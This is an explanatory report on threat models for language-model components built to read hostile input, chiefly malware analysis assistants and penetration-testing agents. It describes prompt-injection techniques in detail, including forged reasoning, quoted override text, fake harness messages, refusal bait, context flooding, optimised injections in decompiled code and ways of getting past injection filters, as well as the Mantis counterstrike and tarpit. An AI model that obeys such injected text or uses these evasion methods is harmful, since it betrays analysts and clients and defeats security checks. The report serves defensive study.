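# Threat models for language model components that are meant to receive hostile input

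## What changes when hostile input is the job

A hostile-input component is a part of a software system, built on a language model, whose job is to read material that an attacker wrote or controls. One example is a malware analysis assistant, which explains what a suspicious program does when an analyst submits it. Another is a penetration-testing agent, which breaks into a client's network with permission and must read whatever the machines there send back. Red-teaming agents attack another model to find its weaknesses and read its replies. The judge, a language model that scores the test, reads the same replies.

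Security engineers usually advise developers to keep untrusted text away from a language model, or at least to filter it first. That advice is useless for components whose job is to process untrusted text. A malware analysis assistant, for example, has to read malware. Its designers have to assume that attack text will arrive every day and that some of it will succeed.

### What a threat model contains

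A threat model is a written account of what the defenders want to protect, from whom, what the attacker can do, and what the defenders assume to be safe. For the malware assistant, the assets include the analyst's computer, any access keys the assistant can reach, and the correctness of the verdict, which is easy to overlook. The attacker is whoever wrote the sample, and they choose every byte of it but usually cannot see the assistant's instructions or change its software. A trust boundary is where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Here it lies where the harness, the software that feeds the model input and runs its tool calls, copies text from the sample into the model's input. The assumptions are the things nobody plans to check, such as whether the harness is clean or the analyst's questions are honest.

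The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes attackers on machine learning in much the same way. The OECD summary of NIST's taxonomy lists the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process. Agents, meaning models that call tools and act over many steps, need a longer inventory. In *AI security testing*, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) asks testers to list every agent, orchestrator (the part that holds the plan), tool, data source and trust boundary, and every surface where outside input enters, including tool outputs.

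### Prompt injection, and why tags do not stop it

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction instead of material to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the candidate has steered the system without direct access to it, which security researchers call indirect injection.

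SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has largely been solved. An attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the user's text separate from the command, so the database never interprets that text as a command. David C argues that a language model can't enforce this separation, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including its instructions. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the classic flaw in which a privileged program uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

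Almost all the agents examined in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) use XML tags to mark where one part of the model's input ends and another begins. Those tags are text, so an attacker can write them too. Model providers have stronger markers, the role tags that label text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how these tags affect a model's internal activations. They trained small classifiers on the activations, using identical web text in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's reasoning scored 85 percent as "own reasoning" with the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the researchers tagged the whole conversation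 as user text, which shows that the style of the writing affected the score more than the tags did.

The same team turned the finding into an attack. An agent with a command line and a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload the file. A plain fake command succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of runs on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26 percent. Adding forged reasoning that sounded like the model's own raised the success rate to between 56 and 70 percent. In a separate check, the researchers reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, and the success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent. All six models attacked came from OpenAI, so the exact rates may not carry over to other families. For a component that receives hostile input, the mechanism matters more than the rates, because attackers have every reason to study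 how its model writes.

### How often agents still fall for it

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest public measurement, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents called business tools, edited code or operated a computer screen. To win, a participant had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no trace of it in its final answer. In most scenarios, programs checked whether the action had occurred, and a judge model usually scored how well it was concealed.

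Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, roughly one in thirty. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents, at 4.82 percent, compared with 3.13 percent for computer-use agents and 2.51 percent for coding agents. One family of near-identical texts, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

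In the threat model Dziemian and colleagues set out, the attacker controlled a fixed part of one outside source, saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call to target. Real attackers rarely know so much, so the researchers present their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to 16 percent of a curated set of successful attacks, compared with 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

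When hostile input is routine, even the lowest success rate makes it likely that an attack will eventually succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.005, that chance passes one half at 139 attempts and 99 percent at 919. Independence is a simplification, but successes in the competition did grow nearly linearly with the number of attempts and showed no sign of leveling off. A busy malware service could receive 919 serious attacks in a morning, while an office assistant might take years to receive that many.

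Attackers who can revise their text do far better. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) had one model write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had authorised the assistant only to read and summarise, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent a reply. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions and had three runs of up to 15 tries. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for untuned emails. Most often it forged an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. The best emails then worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 percent of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6 percent. These results are consistent with the competition's because they count scenarios lost after many tries with feedback instead of single attempts, and the forbidden act was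 milder.

The pair also give an informal argument, with a proof of its core, that no fixed policy can solve this problem. If two situations look identical to the agent, but the user approved the request in one and an attacker invented the approval in the other, the agent must act with the same probability, q, in both. It then wrongly obeys the attacker with probability q and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − q, so lowering one error raises the other. Better verification, such as checking a cryptographic signature, can distinguish the two situations, and the proof does not establish that such situations always arise.

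The dilemma is milder for some hostile-input components than for an email assistant. A malware sample never contains a legitimate request, so a designer can forbid the assistant to act on any request in it without losing anything. The remaining risk is that the assistant believes something false, because it must draw conclusions from a file written entirely by the attacker. A penetration-testing agent faces a harder problem because it must act on information from its target, such as an address, a login page, or an error message.

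### Intended and unintended exposure

Hostile text inside a component does not prove that something has gone wrong, because the exposure may be intended. Exposure is intended when the designers both listed the channel it came through as hostile and set the component's powers on that assumption. For example, suppose a malware assistant reads samples from an upload folder that its designers listed as hostile, and they gave it no access keys. An instruction hidden in a sample is then intended exposure. If the assistant also reads comments on the support ticket that came with the sample, and nobody listed the ticket as hostile, the same instruction in a comment is unintended exposure.

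A filter that looks only at the text therefore cannot separate the two. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian studied a similar problem. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, where one version claimed an authority that the user had never granted. Two widely used injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The detectors were given only the email, but the correct answer depended on what the user had authorised.

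Unintended exposure takes three forms. First, hostile text can reach a component that wasn't built to receive it, such as an office assistant that opens a marketing email containing instructions. The competition's scenarios were of this type. Second, a component that was ready for hostile text can pass it on to another. For example, the malware assistant quotes a line from the sample in its report, and a second agent, which has write access to the company's ticket system, reads the report as if a colleague had written it. Careful designers are more likely to miss this form because the first component worked as intended. Third, a component authorised to attack can reach systems outside its scope, the list of systems and actions that a test may touch, as happened during security evaluations in 2026. The damage then falls on outsiders who may not know about the test.

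### What an attacker can gain

Takeover, where the attacker's text directs the component's tools, is the result most people have in mind. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, and he repeats a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is reading. By that rule, a model reading a malware sample should have no privileges, because the sample's author has none.

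That would limit the damage from a takeover, but an attacker can also gain from a false verdict, without using any tools. The CV with text meant to get it approved is one example, and malware writers now write text with the same aim for the models that examine their programs. Attackers were causing false verdicts in classifiers before they targeted language models. NIST (2025) recounts how someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which led VirusTotal to misclassify the family. That attack worked through the training data rather than a prompt.

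Training a model to resist injections can also make it report fewer of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave 4,300 emails containing human-written injections to two versions of one model and asked for a summary with an alert on anything suspicious. Neither version obeyed an injection, but the ordinary version flagged 89.8 percent of them, while the version trained to resist injection flagged 54.6 percent. Silently ignoring an attack may be tolerable in an email assistant, but it is a failure in a component whose purpose is to report attacks.

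An attacker can prevent the model from reaching a verdict by provoking a refusal or by feeding it so much material that it exhausts its context window, time limit or budget. If the harness holds unexamined files for a human, this delays them, but if it lets them through by default, the attacker has bypassed the check.

Finally, an attack can spread onward when one component carries it to the next. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a traceable marker into injected text and followed it through 950 agent runs on five models, recording whether the text entered a model's input, persisted, passed to another agent and led to an action. All the models were exposed in every run, and they differed only in what happened afterwards. For a hostile-input component, how far the text gets is the right thing to measure, because exposure is a given.

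Research has not covered the four results evenly. According to the University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), most evaluations check whether the model executed the injected instruction and whether its response stayed useful. These tests catch takeover well but can easily miss a wrong malware label or a poisoned line in a report.

### The antivirus precedent

Security software faced this problem earlier. An antivirus engine exists to open hostile files, and for years vendors ran their engines with the highest privileges on the machine. Ormandy (2016), in *How to Compromise Enterprise Endpoint*, published on the site of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, showed the consequences in Symantec and Norton products. Malware authors often compress their programs to disguise them, so the engine contained code to unpack them. One unpacker set aside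 memory according to one size field in the file and then copied in data according to another. The attacker controlled both fields, so a file with mismatched sizes could overwrite memory. On Windows, Symantec ran this code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because the product inspected every file operation, an email could trigger the flaw on arrival, without the victim opening anything. Ormandy judged that attacks using such flaws could spread from machine to machine by themselves.

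A year later Project Zero reported a comparable flaw in Microsoft's malware engine, in a report archived by Exploit-DB as *Microsoft Security Essentials / SCEP (Microsoft Windows 8/8.1/10 / Windows Server)* (2017). The engine judged suspicious JavaScript by interpreting it with full system privileges and no sandbox (a walled-off process with few rights). One function required text but didn't check that its input was text, so a script could pass it a number that the engine then used as a memory address. NIST's official record, *CVE-2017-0290* (2017), lists two consequences, which match what were years later called takeover and no verdict in language models: the attacker could run code of their choice or crash the scanner.

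Microsoft responded in 2018 by splitting its antivirus into two processes. The riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted input and expanding archives, moved into a sandboxed process with low privileges. The privileged process kept the jobs that needed its rights, including repairing infected files, because a compromised sandbox could otherwise have used "repair" to alter programs at will. Microsoft said it had seen no real-world attacks aimed at its antivirus, so the case for the split was based on attacks that researchers had shown to be possible.

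The precedent applies only partly to language models. Microsoft fixed the type error with an update to the engine, but no update can yet stop a language model from confusing data with instructions. Limiting the privileges of the component that reads hostile input still helps, and it matters more when that component has no permanent fix. However, an attacker who controls a sandboxed scanner can still make it report hostile input as "clean".

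### What the general catalogues leave out

OWASP published its latest list of the ten main risks for language model applications on August 4, 2026. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other nine in order: leaks of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, runaway resource use, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, flaws in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which text is stored for retrieval), and careless handling of model output. Each category describes a way an application can fail, regardless of what the application is for. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent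 Risk List* reports that a separate OWASP list for agents begins with the hijacking of an agent's goal.

NIST arranges its taxonomy first by what the attacker wants to break (availability, integrity or privacy, with misuse as a fourth heading for generative models) and then by the capability the attack requires. Takeover and false verdicts fit under integrity, and a missing verdict fits under availability. Onward spread has no heading of its own. NIST lists the VirusTotal case, in which the victim was a service built to receive malware, as an example of poisoning, alongside cases involving a chatbot and a spam filter.

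The general direction of this guidance suits hostile-input components well. In the announcement of OWASP's 2026 list (OWASP, 2026), its founder Steve Wilson recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what it can reach. However, the guidance has specific gaps. OWASP's testing guide has testers use a generative model to score harmful outputs that simple pattern matching would miss, but that step does not list the scoring model as a possible target of those outputs. The guide does list "agent escape" as a threat to agents, but an agent authorised to break into systems needs a finer test, because the same command can be permitted at one address and forbidden at another.

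Likelihood causes the most trouble. Under the procedure in OWASP's guide, a system fails when the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack input is to arrive. For indirect injection, that likelihood depends on whether an attacker can tamper with the data unnoticed before it reaches the model. This makes sense for an assistant that reads company documents, but in a malware laboratory the analysts themselves collect the hostile files, so the attacker does not need to tamper with anything or go unnoticed, and the likelihood is one.

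## Malware that addresses the model analysing it

A malware analysis assistant is the clearest example of a component that receives hostile input, because an attacker wrote everything it has to judge. Since June 2025, researchers have been finding malware containing text that the program doesn't use and the victim never sees. The most likely reader of this text is a language model. In the earliest of these samples, the attacker wanted the model to judge the file harmless, but in several from 2026, the attackers seem to have wanted to stop the model from giving a verdict.

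### From file to verdict

A compiled program is usually too large for its raw bytes to fit in a model's input, so other software has to reduce it first. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) call this software the evidence builder in *ALIBI*. It extracts the file's strings (runs of readable characters, such as web addresses and error messages), its imports (the operating system functions it calls) and its metadata, such as a product name, version number and build date. Some pipelines add the output of a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into approximate source code. The harness puts this material into the prompt below a standing instruction to assess the file, and the model returns a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation. A person or another program then acts on the verdict, for example by blocking a package or moving the file down an analyst's queue.

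Scripts need less preparation. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes scanners for npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, that paste the suspicious file after the instruction, comments included. In an agent, the model requests one function at a time from a decompiler and chooses what to look at next. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes agents of this kind, some of which can also run shell commands on the analyst's machine.

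The attacker's text can enter through almost any of these fields, because the malware's author chose the strings, the function names and the product name. In a script, a comment is enough. Compilers discard comments, so in a compiled program the attacker needs a string that survives compilation. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) distinguishes which tool created a record from who controls the words in it. Even when a decompiler copies a string perfectly, the words are still the attacker's. The harm comes later, if the pipeline treats them as an instruction, as proof of a claim, or as a finding that an earlier step has already confirmed.

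A model that analyses malware is meant to read the text inside submitted samples. When an attack through that text succeeds, the designers' mistake is usually that they gave too much authority to the model's answer, or to the lack of one.

### Asking for a clean verdict

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. The program's author had apparently named it Skynet, and it looked unfinished. It checked whether it was running in a sandbox and tried to collect files such as a private login key, but only printed their contents on the screen. It then set up an anonymous network connection. Check Point Research found a string in the program instructing any model to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware.

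Researchers at Check Point Research made sure that their model could do no damage, then had OpenAI's o3 examine the code. o3 ignored the planted instruction and continued its analysis, and GPT-4.1 did much the same. The attack failed in this test, but the test covered only two models from one company and one clumsily worded instruction. The researchers could only guess why the malware's author had included the instruction.

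MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the sample as case AML.CS0043 and classes it as an "Incident", the same label it gives to a case in which an attacker stole users' emails. According to the entry, the injection had no effect on the models Check Point tried. Counting such entries would therefore give a wrong estimate of how often these attacks succeed.

*Two Years, 17K Downloads*, by the security company Koi, describes a similar attempt in an npm package that posed as an extension to a popular code checker. The package contained a string meant to assure the reader that the code was legitimate and tested. The program never used the string. The attempt backfired because the string itself triggered detection by Koi's scanner.

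Direct override text now tends to fail against leading models, but a false cover story can work better. Choi and colleagues compared the two on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 35 malicious Windows programs that the model had correctly identified. Adding override text turned none of the verdicts benign. Adding a cover story that presented the suspicious functions as the normal work of a security product turned 30 of them benign, although the programs behaved exactly as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant, and the usual effect on them was a lower severity rating or a less confident verdict. Even that can help an attacker, because busy security teams look at the most severe cases first. The researchers built these files themselves, so the result shows what malware authors could do but not how many are doing it.

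### Faking a broken session

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate piece of real malware, an implant that stays on the victim's Mac and takes commands from an operator. It can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

The implant contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes of text in total. The attacker wrapped them in markers like those an analysis harness might use to separate the sample from the harness's instructions, so a model might mistake the messages for output from the harness. Some are fake reports of an expired access token, exhausted memory, a full disk and a series of failed operations, and others are warnings about injection vulnerabilities. According to SentinelLABS, the aim was to make the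 model abort its analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

The Skynet text could work only if the model disobeyed the analyst, but Gaslight's messages don't require disobedience. A model that stops after reading that its machine has run out of memory is acting sensibly on false information. The approach is plausible, because Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can affect which source a model attributes it to more than the tags around it do. However, SentinelLABS inferred the messages' purpose from their text and reported no test on a model. It also noted that VirusTotal's static engines had not yet detected the sample. The fake messages probably didn't cause that, because such engines typically look for known patterns in a file and don't interpret English prose.

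### Provoking a refusal

GuardBreaker is much simpler. ESET, a security company, found it in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download and install a loader, a small program that fetches further malware. The group had added a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the script, containing a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET concluded that the request was meant to trigger a model's safety rules, so that the model would refuse and the scanner would stop before it reached the malicious code.

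ESET took the comment as a sign that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences. This inference is reasonable because the group had checked for well-known analysis programs on the victim's machine in other recent attacks. ESET did not report testing the comment on a model.

The Hades campaign of June 2026 shows how uncertain such inferences can be. A worm (a program that spreads by itself) from the Shai-Hulud family infected Python packages used in biology research. Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, found a 99-line comment at the top of the malicious file that contained requests for weapons instructions and a fake order to suspend all safety rules. Raj read it as padding meant to fill the part of the file that AI tools summarise first. StepSecurity (2026), reporting on the same release of one of the packages,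 described instructions for the model to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis that lists refusal, confusion and premature classification as possible effects on weak pipelines. These accounts disagree about what the attacker wanted, and none reports a test that could settle the question.

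Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, tested several models on a malicious file in an npm package from a recent Shai-Hulud wave. The file opened with text styled as classified documents about weapons, followed by scrambled code. Cohen gave it to the models in the ways people normally use them: in a chatbot, through a programming interface (API), inside a coding agent and on a local computer. Claude's guardrail, a safety filter separate from the model, blocked the analysis in every mode. Gemini's guardrail blocked it through the API, but in the chatbot Gemini identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the scrambled code.

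In the blocked cases, Cohen could see the model's partial analysis before the guardrail replaced it with a refusal. The model had already identified the suspicious code and the planted text, so the attack can succeed even when the model detects it. Cohen adds that the position of the text makes little difference to a scanner that submits the whole file, because the guardrail evaluates all of the input at once. The test covered one file, and vendors adjust their guardrails often, so the difference between products may not have lasted. Still, of these reports on real malware, only this one shows the attack working, and it worked on products in general use. SentinelLABS mentions that leaked Shai-Hulud code also carried a special string meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analysing it.

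Attackers' aims have only partly changed since 2025. If StepSecurity read the Hades text correctly, some attackers in 2026 were still asking for a clean verdict, and the cover-story experiment gives them a reason to keep trying. With so few published samples, the safest conclusion is that attackers have added a second goal rather than replaced the first.

### Why silence is not a clean result

An attacker who wants a clean verdict has to change the model's conclusion, whereas one who wants a refusal only has to make a filter react to a forbidden subject. The filter may not distinguish between a person asking about weapons and a file that mentions them. But a refusal helps the attacker only if the pipeline then lets the unexamined file through.

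An ordinary programming choice can let a package install when the scanner gives no answer. A scanner can return a result of malicious, clean or no answer. The program that acts on the result may check only whether the scanner reported a problem, in which case it treats no answer as clean and installs the package.

Even with the same model, the way a pipeline handles unanswered files can greatly change how much malware it misses. Suppose the model gives no answer for a share r of malicious files and wrongly clears a share m of the rest. A pipeline that treats unanswered files as clean misses r + (1 − r)m of the malware. A pipeline that holds them for other checks misses (1 − r)m, plus whatever those checks miss. If m is 2 percent and attackers can force a refusal on half of their files, the first pipeline misses 51 percent of the malware, while the second misses 1 percent plus whatever the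 other checks miss.

An attacker can also try to prevent a verdict with a large volume of text. ESET mentions an npm package whose main file repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. The attacker apparently hoped to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in. It is not known whether this worked on any scanner.

The outcome would depend largely on the harness. If the harness stops with an error, there is no verdict and the previous arithmetic applies. If it cuts the file to fit and submits only the beginning, the result is worse, because the model may correctly find nothing harmful in pages of repetition. The answer then looks like a normal clean verdict, with no sign that the model never saw the rest. ESET warns that oddly structured files could also lead tools to truncate them or parse only a part. It also suggests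 that attackers could steer an agent toward steps that need human approval and exploit the delay.

### Injection through decompiled code

The text in these samples was written for any model that might read it. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (June 2026), Crawford, Phillips and McClure of the US Naval Postgraduate School studied what an attacker could do with text tuned to a particular model. They used the agent program Cline to connect a model to Ghidra, the US National Security Agency's free decompiler. They then added a string to a small program in a way that made the compiler keep it.

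When the agent requested the program's code from Ghidra, the output included the string. The string imitated part of the agent's own conversation, in which the agent appeared to reject the first decompilation as faulty and receive a corrected one. The "corrected" code came from a different program. If the attack worked, the agent described that program to the analyst instead.

A genetic algorithm, adapted from an attack tool named AutoDAN, found the wording. It began with a pool of candidate phrases, kept the best ones, recombined them and swapped in synonyms. To score a candidate, it placed the phrase in the full conversation, q, and calculated how likely the model was to produce the desired answer, t, made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ:

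log P(t | q) = Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A higher score means the model is closer to giving the attacker's answer. Calculating the score requires the probabilities the model assigns to each token. An attacker can get these from an open model running on their own computer, but commercial services generally reveal much less.

The team tried four harmless programs. One printed a greeting, but the model reported that it printed Fibonacci numbers. Another created a file, but the model reported that it added two numbers. The other two had two functions each, with an injected string in each function. All four attacks worked on Qwen3-8B, the small open model the team had used to find the wording, and on the much larger GPT-OSS-120B without further tuning. In the greeting example, GPT-OSS-120B listed the real greeting among the program's printed text but still gave the wrong description.

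Four toy programs are weak evidence about real malware, and Crawford and colleagues tested no commercial frontier model. Ghidra also cuts off strings longer than 2,048 characters, which limits how much false code an attacker can insert. The team acknowledges that a human reading the code would easily notice such a long, pointless string.

In a follow-up study, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Crawford and McClure (2026) examined whether a filter could catch the injected text before the model read it. They used the same method to make 20 attack programs. Their simplest filter searched for the angle brackets around the fake conversation markers. When they replaced these with square brackets, the filter caught none of the 20. The substitution also weakened the attacks, but not enough to make the filter useful. The success rate fell from 100 to 40 percent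 on Qwen3-8B and from 65 to 50 percent on GPT-OSS-120B.

The second filter was a small neural network that classified text using a language model's internal representations. The researchers trained and tested it on tool output from 100 ordinary programs and 40 attack programs. It recognised all 20 new attacks in Ghidra's list of strings, whichever brackets they used. In the decompiled code, where the agent reads the text, it flagged only 15 of 24 functions.

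Crawford and McClure then ran the genetic algorithm against the filter and the model together. It found text that got past both for all 20 programs when the filter received only the list of strings, and for 13 of 20 when the filter received the decompiled code. Both results assume that the attacker can read the filter's score after every attempt. Few attackers can do that against a private service, but if the filter is public, they can test against their own copy as often as they like. The researchers also kept the text out of the string list while leaving it in the decompiled code, and 18 of those 20 attacks succeeded. This method doesn't need the filter's score, because a filter that reads only the string list never receives the text.

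### The advice tested against the samples

SentinelLABS tells builders of analysis tools to treat the contents of samples as adversarial input and never as instructions. The rule applies directly to Skynet, whose text was only an instruction. It helps less with Gaslight, whose messages mostly describe conditions instead of giving orders, and whose markers imitate the ones a harness might use to enforce the rule. The harness can better protect against Gaslight by checking its own memory, disk and access token, which the sample's author cannot write to, and disregarding claims about them in the model's input. The rule gives almost no protection against GuardBreaker, because a forbidden subject can trigger a guardrail even when the harness has labelled the text as data.

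Santos-Grueiro tested how well an agent is protected when the harness presents a sample's contents purely as data. The experiment ran two models on 20 programs, each containing text that suggested an unsafe action to the agent. Without protection, the models proposed the action in 35 of the 40 cases. With the contents presented as data, they still proposed it in 15. A check outside the model, which permitted only actions that the analyst had authorised, then blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 legitimate requests in matching cases. The published analyses of Skynet, Gaslight and GuardBreaker describe no attempt to take over an agent's tools, but an analyst who gives the model a command line should plan for one.

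A cover story gets around a rule against following instructions in the file, because it contains no instructions. Choi and colleagues tried a defensive prompt that asked the model to verify the file's claims about itself. The prompt roughly halved the number of benign verdicts, but the model still judged 42.9 percent of the malicious samples benign.

SentinelLABS also advises builders to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model altogether. With GuardBreaker this is easy, because comments don't affect what the script does. The harness can remove them before the model sees the script and keep the original for a human. An attacker could respond by moving the bait into a string, and the harness cannot remove every string because strings often reveal what malware does.

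ESET advises that missing output should trigger further checks. Cohen agrees that a refusal must not count as a pass, and would send the file to conventional analysis, a sandbox or a person. This defeats GuardBreaker even if the bait works. It also works against Gaslight when the model aborts or refuses. But if Gaslight's fake messages only persuade the model to finish early, the model will still produce a report, which may look complete. The harness therefore needs its own record of what the model examined, so that it can treat any gap as missing output. The same record would expose a file that overflowed the context window. None of these measures would help against a successful version of Skynet or a cover story, because those attacks lead the model to give a confident answer.

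Holding files for review whenever the model refuses to analyse them lets attackers flood the reviewers' queue. Refusal bait is only text, so attackers can add it to thousands of files. Unless automated checks clear most of the queue, the bait will still delay everyone waiting for a verdict, even when it no longer gets malware through.

ESET also advises against giving any single model sole authority to declare code safe. Cohen's results support this, since ChatGPT analysed the file that Claude's guardrail blocked. But the benefit depends on the models failing independently. The Naval Postgraduate School's attacks carried over from one model to another, and two models that share an evidence builder also receive the same planted text.

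Adding more analysis tools can create a similar illusion of agreement. Santos-Grueiro combined the output of three tools and found that a rule requiring several pieces of support accepted a false claim in all 32 cases. The rule counted records separately although they came from a single origin in the program. When the rule instead grouped records by origin, it accepted none of the false claims and kept all 32 true ones.

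Conventional detection adds a check that does not depend on a model's reading of English. Cohen points out that several features of the Shai-Hulud package were suspicious regardless of what a model concluded, including a script that ran at installation in a package supposedly containing only type definitions. But the same change to a file can defeat both the model and conventional detection. After Choi and colleagues modified their samples, 10 of 39 also got past Windows Defender, which had detected them before, apparently because the modification altered the files' structure.

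Cohen's last recommendation is to treat an attempted injection as evidence of malware. This applies to Skynet, Gaslight and GuardBreaker, since ordinary software has little reason to contain fake system failures or requests for weapons designs. Koi caught the npm package this way. Security tools and test datasets contain attack text for legitimate reasons, so a match should raise suspicion but not decide the verdict. The check has much less to detect when malware uses a good cover story, because legitimate software also carries a product name and a description of what it does.

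## Penetration-testing agents attacked by their targets

A penetration-testing agent uses its target's replies to decide what to do next, so it can't disregard the target's text the way a malware assistant can disregard requests in a sample. An open port suggests a service to try, and a password left in a file suggests a login. Whoever controls the target therefore writes much of the material the agent plans from. The agent carries out those plans with a command line, hacking tools and, in many cases, access to its operator's keys.

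### The parts of a penetration-testing agent

A client orders a penetration test to learn what a real attacker could do. A human tester scans the target for running services, picks one that looks weak, tries to exploit it, and uses any access gained to get further into the target. An agent does the same work in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again.

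*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli et al., 2026) divides penetration-testing agents into three parts. The orchestrator runs the agent's loop and holds what is valuable: the plan, the memory of earlier tests, the keys for paid access to the model, and any rules about what the agent may do. The worker runs the commands. It is usually a container, a walled-off environment that shares the core of the host computer's operating system. It typically runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The front end is the command line or web page where the operator starts the test and reads the findings.

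To find out which services a target runs, the model requests a scan. The orchestrator passes the command to the worker, which scans the target and returns the output to the model through the orchestrator. The target's owner controls part of that output, because each service reports its own name and version. Hostile text can therefore reach the model in the first minute of a normal test. What an attacker can do with it depends heavily on the boundary between the worker and the orchestrator, because the orchestrator holds secrets, none of which the worker needs.

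### Why the target is the natural attacker

An agent can be attacked through the target even when the client owns it and wants the test to succeed, because clients don't control everything on their machines. A criminal may already have broken in, and many websites let outsiders post text. Testers also examine servers they have reason to distrust. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, use the example of a researcher who sends an agent to test a suspicious server. Criminals already use such agents without permission, and the owners of their targets have good reason to fight back.

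In *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, T Y and Nath (2026) sort attackers by what each can reach. Some can tamper with the model's training, and others with the connections between agents and their tools. The attacker T Y and Nath consider most realistic can only influence what the agent reads while it runs. This attacker doesn't have to find a way into the tester's company, because the agent connects to the attacker's machine and requests a response.

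### Mantis: the target fights back

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes an early version of the attack, built as a defence. A machine's owner installs a program called Mantis to sabotage hostile agents. Mantis adds decoy services to the machine, such as a file server that anyone can log in to or a login page with an obvious database flaw. These weaknesses often feature in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Models have learned from public material about such exercises, so they tend to try these weaknesses early.

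The decoy behaves normally until the agent exploits it, when Mantis adds a prompt injection to the reply. Anyone who exploits a planted flaw is probably hostile, and the team found that an agent was easier to steer in the middle of a successful attack. An injection that presented its command as the last step of the attack worked better than one telling the model to ignore its instructions. Formatting codes hid the injection from a human looking at a terminal, but the model still received all of it.

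Defenders could use Mantis for either of two purposes. In a "counterstrike", the injection led the agent to run a command that gave the defender control of the attacker's machine. In a "tarpit", it sent the agent into a fake file system where every folder contained more folders, with names that suggested backups and certificates. The team never saw an agent turn back. A single folder could list thousands of entries, which also raised the attacker's bill for using the model.

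The team tested three agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines rated "very easy", with ten runs per configuration. Without Mantis, the agents retrieved the hidden text in six to ten out of ten runs. With Mantis, the defender achieved its aim in about 95.4 percent of runs, and the agents' success rate fell below 3 percent. The easy machines made the test harder for Mantis because an agent needed only a few steps to reach the real weakness.

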